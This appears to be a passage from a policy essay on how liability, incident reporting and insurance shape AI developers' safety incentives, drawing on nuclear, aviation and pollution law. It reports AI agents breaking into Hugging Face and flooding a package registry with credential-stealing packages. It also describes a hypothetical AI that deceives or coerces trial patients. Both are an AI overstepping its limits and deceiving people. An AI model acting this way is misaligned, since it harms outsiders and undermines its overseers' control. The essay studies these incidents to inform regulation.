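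Certification might help with the first model. Suppose Ball's scheme required $5m of extra safeguards and protected the developer from claims over misuse. The developer would make $5m and release the model, whereas strict liability alone would have prevented the release. The extra safeguards might also reduce the damage.

The developer would have much less reason to volunteer for certification if it expected to win most negligence cases. If it expected only $1m a year in claims, it wouldn't spend $5m to avoid them. Ball's exchange therefore works better when the developer faces substantial liability without a certificate. This gives supporters of certification a reason to want a fairly strict rule for developers without one.

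Once certified, the developer would not be liable for misuse. If its engineers then found a $1m improvement that would prevent another $10m of damage, they could justify it to their managers only on grounds of goodwill or the company's reputation, unless the certifier knew about the improvement and required it.

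## Whether liable companies look for faults or avoid finding them

A company that tests its software may find a fault in time to fix it. The test also leaves a record, and if someone is later injured, a lawyer can use that record to prove that the company knew about the danger and did too little.

A good record can also help a company defend itself. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, both sides rely on the company's safety testing. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its model a day before Google's. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model passed.

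### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating risks. His argument has four premises:

1. Any company that sells a dangerous product has commercial reasons not to study the danger too closely, because bad findings can damage its reputation.
2. Lawsuits strengthen those reasons. A test result can help a victim prove that the product caused an injury. If it also shows that the company knew of the risk, a court may award punitive damages.
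3. In other industries, regulators push companies the other way. American agencies can require tests of chemicals and order recalls of cars, but AI developers face no comparable regime.
4. Outsiders can't easily do the investigating instead, because a few companies hold most of the expertise and information about frontier models.

The effect of lawsuits is the hardest of these to judge, because diligent testing is also evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but thinks a thorough record of testing gives claimants' lawyers more to attack. His point about regulators applies better to the United States than to Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

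He has good evidence that outsiders depend on the developers. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test models, and some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also need the developers' permission to examine the models. An injured person may therefore struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to testify.

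### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, a company must pay whether or not it knew about a fault. An internal warning that managers ignored therefore does less damage in court, and the company has a reason to find faults before they cause harm.

Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution. Proof of what a company knew can still lead to punitive damages or a larger jury award for pain and suffering. And the victim must still prove that the product caused the harm, which may be impossible without the company's records.

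Suppose a software company notices that its taxis sometimes brake late for cyclists at dusk. There is a one-in-five chance that the software is at fault, and an investigation would cost £20,000. A fault would cause £500,000 of harm unless the company spent £50,000 to correct it. Investigating and, if necessary, correcting the software has an expected cost of £30,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost to society of £100,000, but the company pays only for harm that victims can prove.

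| Share of harm victims can prove without an investigation | Expected damages if the company does nothing | Expected cost of investigating and correcting | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £100,000 | £30,000 | Investigate |
| Half | £50,000 | £30,000 | Investigate |
| One fifth | £20,000 | £30,000 | Do nothing |

The company investigates only if victims could prove more than 30% of the harm without its help. Past crashes make it more reluctant to investigate. Suppose the fault, if it exists, has already caused £400,000 of harm, and an investigation would let victims prove all of it instead of half. This would add £40,000 to the company's expected damages. In the table's middle row, investigating would then leave the company £20,000 worse off, even under strict liability.

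Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could increase the damages against a developer that loses a case and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Doubling the damages for future harm would change the decision in the table's last row, because doing nothing would then cost the company £40,000. If victims could prove only a tenth of the harm, the law would have to more than triple the damages. He also proposes extra damages against developers that don't employ independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe, but he doubts that such penalties would be enough.

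The need to prove a cause can also affect how a developer releases a model. A developer that sells access over the internet can keep logs that connect a cyberattack to its model. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims may never learn which model the attackers used. Under negligence, a court could find a developer careless for publishing a dangerous model without good reason. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability has nothing similar to offset the advantage of being hard to trace. He overstates this a little, because investigators will sometimes trace an attack anyway, and the developer would then have to pay.

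Courts can also make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that when a careless act is wrongful because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. But a claimant has to prove carelessness before using this rule, so what the company knew could still matter even if the law made it strictly liable.

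### Investigations after cyberattacks

Company responses to cyberattacks offer some evidence of how companies investigate when they expect lawsuits. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include several insurance professionals, argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury findings that could prevent another incident. They base the claim on an interview study, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023).

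After a cyberattack, an American company often has a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators, because courts keep some communications between lawyers and their experts confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers in the main group said they always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they usually told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

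Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when attackers had got past good security. Several were unlikely to want one when the company's security was extremely poor. The worst failures may therefore be the least documented, although other companies could learn the most from them.

Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made them doubt that they could keep reports confidential. One went from obtaining written reports in about three quarters of cases to a quarter at most. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that some later federal decisions have also made it harder to protect such documents. Companies may write fewer reports if judges order them to hand reports over more often.

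*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses the same interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it explains more about the insurers. A company that calls its cyber insurer's hotline usually reaches a law firm, which recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The insurer pays the claim but relies mainly on spoken reports, and often receives no written account that would help it advise its other customers.

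Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Woods told The Stack that the most extreme approach is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less. That fits the idea that fear of litigation discourages written reports, though the two countries differ in other ways.

The lawyers worried mostly about evidence of poor security, which would help a claimant prove carelessness. Strict liability might reduce that worry, so the findings apply better to a developer facing negligence claims than to one that must pay regardless of fault.

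Schwarcz and colleagues propose making the investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring the company to disclose specified technical evidence. An engineer could then write frankly about what to change without the company being able to hide the facts of the attack.

### Britain's offences for hiding safety information

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorised self-driving entity commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information the regulator has required. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

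The maximum prison sentence rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about. Suppose a taxi company's tests show that its cars often fail to detect cyclists on wet roads at dusk. The regulator demands all the wet-road results, and the company leaves these out. Months later, one of its taxis kills a cyclist at dusk in the rain.

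Prosecutors would have to show that the missing results would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk of such a crash, but not that the regulator would have kept the taxi off the road. The company could avoid the more serious charge by proving that its omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because it had since corrected the software.

A company can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. If a company commits an information offence, a senior manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. The government may also require each entity to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. The nominated person is guilty of the company's information offence too unless they prove that they were diligent. They therefore have a strong reason to ask the engineers awkward questions, although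 a junior employee in that role might have trouble getting full answers.

Engineers have some protection when they cooperate. The regulator can require a company to bring in a current or former worker for an interview, but prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the worker in a criminal trial, with exceptions such as a trial for giving false information. The protection doesn't cover claims for damages.

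These offences punish concealment more directly than ignorance, because a company can't withhold the results of a test it never ran. But the Act lets the government require entities to collect information as well as share it. A company that assures the regulator, without checking, that its taxis are safe at dusk would also find it hard to prove diligence if the claim turned out to be false.

### Investigating without assigning blame

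The Act separately requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes, search premises, seize equipment, and require the police to let them interview a suspect first. Anyone who obstructs them could face up to two years in prison.

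An inspector's report may include findings from which readers could infer blame, but it may not give an opinion on who was to blame. It is a crime to pass on information an inspector has gathered unless the law authorises the disclosure. The government can later make regulations on who may receive that information and whether courts may use the reports. Until it does, an engineer can't know how safe it is to speak frankly.

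The inspectors are also not fully separate from enforcement. They are civil servants who report their findings to the transport secretary, the minister who can suspend a company's authorisation. The government could reassure companies by restricting in the regulations how its enforcement staff may use the findings.

Aviation has long protected people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The American aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who accidentally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, although this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. American law also keeps the accident investigation board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, but claimants can use the factual evidence the board collects.

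Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymous reporting database for AI modelled on NASA's. It could reveal faults that no victim or regulator would otherwise notice. However, a pilot is on the aircraft and shares the danger, whereas an AI developer's managers are usually far from the harm. A company that received immunity for every fault it reported might also report faults instead of correcting them. NASA's system avoids much of this problem because it protects individuals from the regulator and doesn't release airlines from paying injured passengers.

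### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Under the EU's revised product liability directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

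The guest injured by the robot mower could ask for the update's test results. If the software company refused, she would no longer have to prove that its vision model was defective, so refusing would gain the company little. She might not even need the documents, because a court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Running into a sleeping person would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

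A company that never tested its update has no test results to withhold. But a court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. To overcome that presumption, the company would need evidence that its product was safe, such as good test results. A company that had chosen not to test would have little such evidence.

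These rules reduce the advantage of not knowing about faults, but don't remove it. A company that expects bad results may still prefer not to test, especially for a subtle fault that a victim couldn't show was likely. Judges can order a manufacturer to hand over or organise the evidence it has, but the disclosure rules don't require it to have looked for faults.

### Reporting AI incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, whether or not anyone sues. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and then applied it to models without adapting it. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental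 rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 but damaged no physical objects. The break-in fitted the definition poorly because "property" appears to mean physical things, though the Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. It was also unclear whether the Act covered the main model in the attack, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

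OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office anyway. It did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The law may not have required a report, so this one case doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to hide anything, but it shows how much reporting currently depends on the developer's own reading of the rules.

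California's SB 53 has similar gaps. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. The category for catastrophic harm starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they decide which assessments to carry out. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

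The institute wants California to require reports of observable events, such as a model's attack on another computer system, even if no one is harmed. It also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would directly address deliberate ignorance. For Europe, it suggests either protecting developers from sanctions when they report, as in aviation, or promising gentler enforcement for those that report everything.

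### One company with most of the evidence

Making one company liable can bring together evidence that would otherwise be split among several. If three makers share responsibility for a taxi, the camera supplier may see only the cameras that customers return, while the software company sees only driving records. A single liable company has reason to collect both, and could then notice that fogged cameras and late braking occur together. If the law releases the camera supplier from liability, the supplier may also be more willing to admit a fault, unless its contract requires it to reimburse the liable company for damages.

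But companies that share liability also have a financial reason to expose each other's mistakes. In the cyclist's case, a car maker that had paid her could recover most of the money by proving that the software was mainly at fault. Under channelling, it would owe nothing, so it would not have this reason to look for faults in the software. Lawsuits can also uncover faults that companies miss or ignore. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds (2016), who found that claimants' lawyers helped to start American car recalls, partly by paying engineers to examine the designs.

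Britain keeps some of that outside scrutiny, because motor insurers that want to recover what they paid out have a reason to investigate. A road crash also leaves damaged vehicles, witnesses and usually a police report, so the entity would have trouble hiding it, even though it could hide its test results.

A developer that runs its own AI model can conceal a fault much more easily. A hospital whose computers have failed may not know that the attackers used an AI model, let alone which one, and the developer may have the only logs. If the law made that developer solely liable and let it decide what records to keep, the company with the most to lose from the evidence would control nearly all of it. The institute proposes that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years and that the state be able to examine their systems. These requirements would make concentrated liability considerably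 safer in the case of AI.

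## Harm larger than the liable company can pay

When the law makes one company liable, victims depend on that company for compensation, and it may not have enough money to pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. They therefore take too little care, and may also take up an activity that does more harm than good.

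The software company in the earlier taxi example could do both. It has only £500,000 to lose, so it would bear at most a quarter of the £2m harm from an accident and would skip the £20,000 of basic testing that would cut the risk from 5% to 2%. It would also run the night service worth £50,000, because it expects to pay only £25,000 in damages, even though the expected harm from its untested taxis is £100,000.

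Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that does basic testing owes nothing if a court accepts that testing as reasonable care, whereas under strict liability, testing only makes a claim less likely.

| What the company can lose | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | Doesn't test | Doesn't test |
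| £500,000 | Doesn't test | Tests |
| £1m | Tests | Tests |

The company starts testing once it has £400,000 to lose under negligence, but only at about £667,000 under strict liability. Making a small company strictly liable could therefore make it less careful. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions require money instead of effort, but that doesn't happen here, even after deducting the cost of the tests from the company's assets.

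Channelling liability to one company leaves victims worse off when that company cannot pay, because it releases everyone else who might have paid. Under joint liability, an injured cyclist could still claim compensation from the car maker.

### Poor subsidiaries and rich developers

A rich group could limit its losses by placing liability in a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose a car group worth £5bn sets up a subsidiary with £500,000 and makes it the liable company, while the rest of the group keeps the profits from the taxis. If an accident caused £2m of harm, the group would lose only £500,000 unless a court made the parent company pay too.

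*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) discusses extending liability to parent companies. This puts both companies' assets at risk, and it improves care most when the parent can see what the subsidiary does, as a parent that sets its subsidiary's testing budget usually can.

The choice of which company to hold liable matters more when some companies can't pay for all the harm. Pommey (2026) shows that in this case, contrary to the standard result, it can matter how a regulator divides penalties among the parties. So moving liability from a poor retailer to a rich AI provider could change the engineering even if the two companies tried to reverse the move by contract.

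An AI system could do far more damage than even the largest developers could pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company. He thinks a bill of that size is extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could quite plausibly bankrupt some start-ups. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, gives the example of a million deaths. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to prevent further deaths.

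### Requiring money or insurance

A financial-standing rule keeps companies with too little money out of the activity. Shavell proved in 2005 that the best requirement is usually lower than the possible harm. In the taxi example, a company with £700,000 would do the right amount of testing, but it would give up the night service, which does more harm than good even with testing, only if it had more than £1.5m to lose. A regulator that required the full £2m would shut out some careful start-ups for no further gain.

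The main weakness of a minimum-asset rule is that it judges companies by their wealth. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A requirement to hold $2m would exclude an owner who has less than that but could easily pay the expected loss. The regulator must also keep checking a company's assets, because the company can show it has the money when it applies and pay it out to shareholders a year later.

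Compulsory insurance would let that owner operate. Suppose an insurer covered the taxi company for the full £2m and could see whether it tested. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be £40,000 with basic testing and £100,000 without. Spending £20,000 on testing would therefore cut the company's premium by £60,000, however little money the company had. The company would also drop the night service, which could not cover the £60,000 combined cost of testing and insurance.

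But if the insurer can't see whether the company tests, the premium is the same either way and the company doesn't test. Insurance could then make things worse, since a company with £1m would have tested without insurance. The insurer could make the company pay the first £700,000 of any claim, which would restore the incentive to test, but only for companies that have £700,000.

Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm overall if their inspections and prices prevent more harm than the cover causes. He expects this mainly for catastrophes that injure people who aren't customers, because customers already punish companies whose products fail them. He wants a narrow insurance requirement for AI catastrophes, preferably through a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. He would bar developers from relying on a *pure captive*, an insurer that a company owns to cover only itself. A captive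 would raise much the same problem as the car group's subsidiary.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he also reports that critics have documented insurers charging too little to win customers, or encouraging box-ticking.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurer would cover the worst disasters. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and several fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky, because a system that would do that could have done something far worse.

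Weil would calculate one patient's share of the punitive damages, S, as:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is this patient's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for everyone the system injures.
- EP measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they cut the larger risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
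- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose the system created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $100m, and the developer expects to pay patients $20m in compensation. A patient with a typical injury who receives $1m in compensation would get another $5m in punitive damages. The developer expects to pay $120m in all. Halving the chance of disaster would save it $50m, even if just as many patients fell ill. Halving the number of illnesses would save it $10m in compensation but leave the punitive total at $100m.

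The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on small accidents. A developer that prevented all of them would owe nothing, even if the disaster remained just as likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might prevent the accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the danger much, and says this is why EP should be weighted heavily. He also acknowledges in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for disasters that come without warning. Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the related smaller harms may be hard to find.

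Juries would also struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a system could take each route to disaster and how likely it would be to do so. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the damages would differ by the same factor. A developer might avoid running tests whose results could later multiply what it owes.

The award could itself be too large to collect. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued eight billion lives at $10m each, the award for that risk would be $80bn, four times what Trout thinks insurers could cover.

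### How nuclear power pays for accidents

Governments met the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the insurance then available could not reassure investors. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, European countries adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to countries worldwide, followed in 1963. Both conventions channel liability to the plant's operator, regardless of fault.

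The Paris system now has three layers of money: at least €700m from the operator's insurance, at least €500m from the national government and at least €300m from the participating governments together. The Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997, sets a lower minimum of roughly $400m (300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit).

Japanese law also channels liability to the operator, but sets no upper limit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, owed all the compensation, and the reactor suppliers owed the victims nothing. The operator couldn't pay it all, so the government created a body to finance the payments, to which other nuclear operators also contributed. Unlimited liability had not made the operator careful enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic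 overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident.

India also tried to keep suppliers careful. Its 2010 law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused an accident. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell on those terms, and in December 2025 Parliament replaced the law with one that dropped this right. The operator can still recover money if a contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage intentionally, much as under the Paris Convention.

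The United States gets a similar result. Suppliers can still be liable, but the operator's insurance covers anyone who is. Trout and colleagues put the first layer of coverage, from insurers, at about $500m. The second is a shared industry fund of about $13bn, which the operators of all American reactors would pay into after a serious accident at any one of them. Beyond that, victims would depend on the government. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability doesn't limit the harm.

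A shared fund gives each nuclear operator a reason to care about the safety of other operators' reactors. Its main weakness is that a careless operator pays only part of the cost of its own accident. If five AI developers shared a $10bn loss equally, the one that caused it would pay only $2bn. To counter this, the fund would have to inspect its members and charge the careless ones more.

American nuclear operators did something close to this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. Their mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how the institute once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs as a result.

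Channelling may have contributed little to the operators' decision to act. Trout and colleagues write that the operators acted because they realised how much damage to their own plants was uninsured. That concern is unrelated to their liability to neighbours.

### A nuclear model for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers of frontier models, with compulsory insurance. The scheme would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The cap would keep premiums affordable, but Trout would set it well above what developers could pay themselves, so the insured amount would exceed what they have at stake now. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and the total that insurers could owe, so they could offer more cover.

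He also thinks insurance would correct for developers' optimism. The developers that succeed may well be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay every year for a remote loss. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks. They would then have no competitors to copy their work, so they would have more reason to pay for inspections and safety research.

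Trout suggests that a cap far above $200bn would produce little extra care, but he later estimated that commercial insurers could cover only a tenth of that $200bn. Governments would have to cover most of the rest. In a companion paper, he suggests that governments charge developers risk-based fees and spend the money on AI safety research.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind needs. A reactor meltdown is easy to identify, but investigators may argue for months over whether an AI model made a cyberattack possible. Kierans and colleagues support the comparison with nuclear power but concede that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear.

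The more serious difficulty is that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, whereas a nuclear operator runs its own plant every day. Making the developer exclusively liable would also release the hospital or retailer that uses the model from liability, even though that user may be the only party able to take some precautions.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Trout and colleagues found dedicated AI insurance policies with limits of up to $50m, a twentieth of the $1bn in property damage that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention AI, so insurers haven't priced it.

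*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in just over half of the combinations and excluded it in about a fifth. The rest were unclear. The comparison relies mostly on public descriptions, and the contracts may well cover less.

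| Risk | Insurers' public position |
|---|---|
| An AI model states something false | Several dedicated policies |
| A model becomes less accurate over time | Munich Re has backed performance guarantees since 2018 |
| A criminal imitates an executive on video | Coalition covers the response, but the stolen money may depend on a separate crime policy |
| An autonomous vehicle or agent causes harm | Specialist cover, including a programme for Uber announced in March 2026 |
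| Staff use AI without permission | No dedicated cover, and several exclusions |
| One model's failure harms many insured companies | No product covers the combined loss |

AI exclusions are becoming more common in liability insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues matched to 39 of the 55 threats.

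The last row of the table matters most for concentrated liability. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures from ordinary policies and cover them separately. Insurers are therefore least willing to cover the largest risk faced by the developer, which is the company the law would hold liable.

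Investors might cover some of the harm that the liable company cannot pay for. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They argue that the bonds could also push developers towards tougher safety standards.

### Whether premiums can reward safer engineering

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to find out, before covering an AI agent, whether it only recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and whether the company can return to an earlier version. They also advise having experts attack the system, and feeding false data to one agent in a group to see whether the error spreads. Many insurers do not yet follow this advice. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while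 only a fifth of businesses in another said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but these are a poor guide to the risks of AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims came from much weaker systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. But it considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive.

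Tests of AI models could partly replace claims data. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from similarly capable models, the results differed dramatically, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. An insurer could measure that difference before anyone sued. For catastrophes, which have produced no claims, AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the American government describe hypothetical disasters to insurers and ask them to estimate the losses, as it already does for terrorism.

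Insurers could also pool their claims data. Malpractice insurers did this for anaesthetists in response to rising premiums in the 1970s, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. AI insurers have less reason to share, because each hopes its own data will give it an advantage.

An insurance discount changes the engineering only if it exceeds the cost of the safety work. The taxi company's insurer could take £60,000 off the premium if it knew that basic testing cut the risk of an accident from 5% to 2%. If it knew only that testing helped somewhat, it might offer £10,000, and the company would not spend £20,000 on testing to get it.

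## Measured effects of liability on safety in other industries

Concentrated liability for software is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but economists have studied older changes in liability for aircraft, factories and medical devices. Most of these studies compare a group affected by the change with a similar unaffected group. If accidents fall by 20% in the affected group and by 5% in the other, the estimated effect of the change is a fall of about 15 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and it works only if accidents in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change.

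### Pilots who could no longer sue

Until 1994, Americans could sue a small-aircraft maker over any plane it had ever built, including ones from the 1930s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of liability. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended product liability claims against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old.

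A maker could do little in 1994 about the design of a plane it had sold in 1975. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, could therefore study how pilots and owners responded while the planes stayed the same. They compared planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the 1994 Act, controlling for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), used 20,000 aircraft from the national register and official accident records for 1982 to 2003, and found that ending the maker's liability cut a plane's accident risk by about 11%. Tabarrok gives the published figure as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

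Two checks support the result. Accidents fell by almost the same amount for planes that turned 18 after the Act took effect, and Helland and Tabarrok found no fall when they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987.

Their explanation is that pilots and owners took more care because they could no longer expect damages from the maker.

| What pilots and owners did | Estimated change when the maker's liability ended |
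|---|---|
| Flew at night | Down 67%, from a small base |
| Kept the plane in active use | Down about 5% |
| Total hours flown | No clear change |
| Had the plane inspected within the past year | Up 14.5% |
| Took the recorded precautions, combined | Up about 10% |

The last two figures come from accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone. Planes in other accidents may be unusually badly maintained, whereas sudden bad weather should catch careful and careless pilots about equally often.

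The main doubt concerns serious accidents, because only minor ones fell, and these made up just 12% of the total. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that minor accidents almost disappeared, a drop they themselves consider too large. In their working paper, they also suggest that the Act would prevent about 58 deaths a year, but this seems to assume that deaths fell in line with all accidents. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a similar fall in accidents but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

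Manufacturers' liability may also have kept people flying older planes. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. It estimates that the ageing fleet then raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. These estimates assume that liability caused the lost sales, and they don't show whether it had made the new planes safer.

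The fifth premise of the case for concentration concerns the care taken by people whom the law releases from liability, but people who expect compensation may also take less care. The pilots seem to have taken more care after losing the right to sue, even though they already risked their lives in a crash. The owner of a self-driving car might put off a safety update if someone else would pay for the consequences. This is a good reason for Britain's rule that an insurer can refuse to pay such an owner for his own injuries.

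### Parent companies and toxic waste

A 1980 American law, often called Superfund, makes companies pay to clean up land they have polluted. Cleanups cost $43m on average, and some polluters go bankrupt before paying. Until 1998, whether the government could then pursue the parent company depended on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or could have done so. Others required much more, such as fraud or another abuse of the subsidiary's separate legal status. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so a parent that only appointed directors and approved budgets was no longer liable.

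Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where parents gained this protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. They used the Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003 for the plants of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents were newly protected increased their ground pollution by about 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their pollution didn't rise.

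Output and employment barely changed, so extra production doesn't explain the extra waste. Instead, the plants became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing the production process, for example by modifying equipment. The study found no similar decline in improvements to operating practices, such as better record-keeping. A software company in the same position might keep its incident log up to date but stop paying for new tests.

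The increase was mostly in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. This pattern also fits the example of the car group that makes a subsidiary with little money the liable company.

The companies reported their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate. But pollution also rose among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling.

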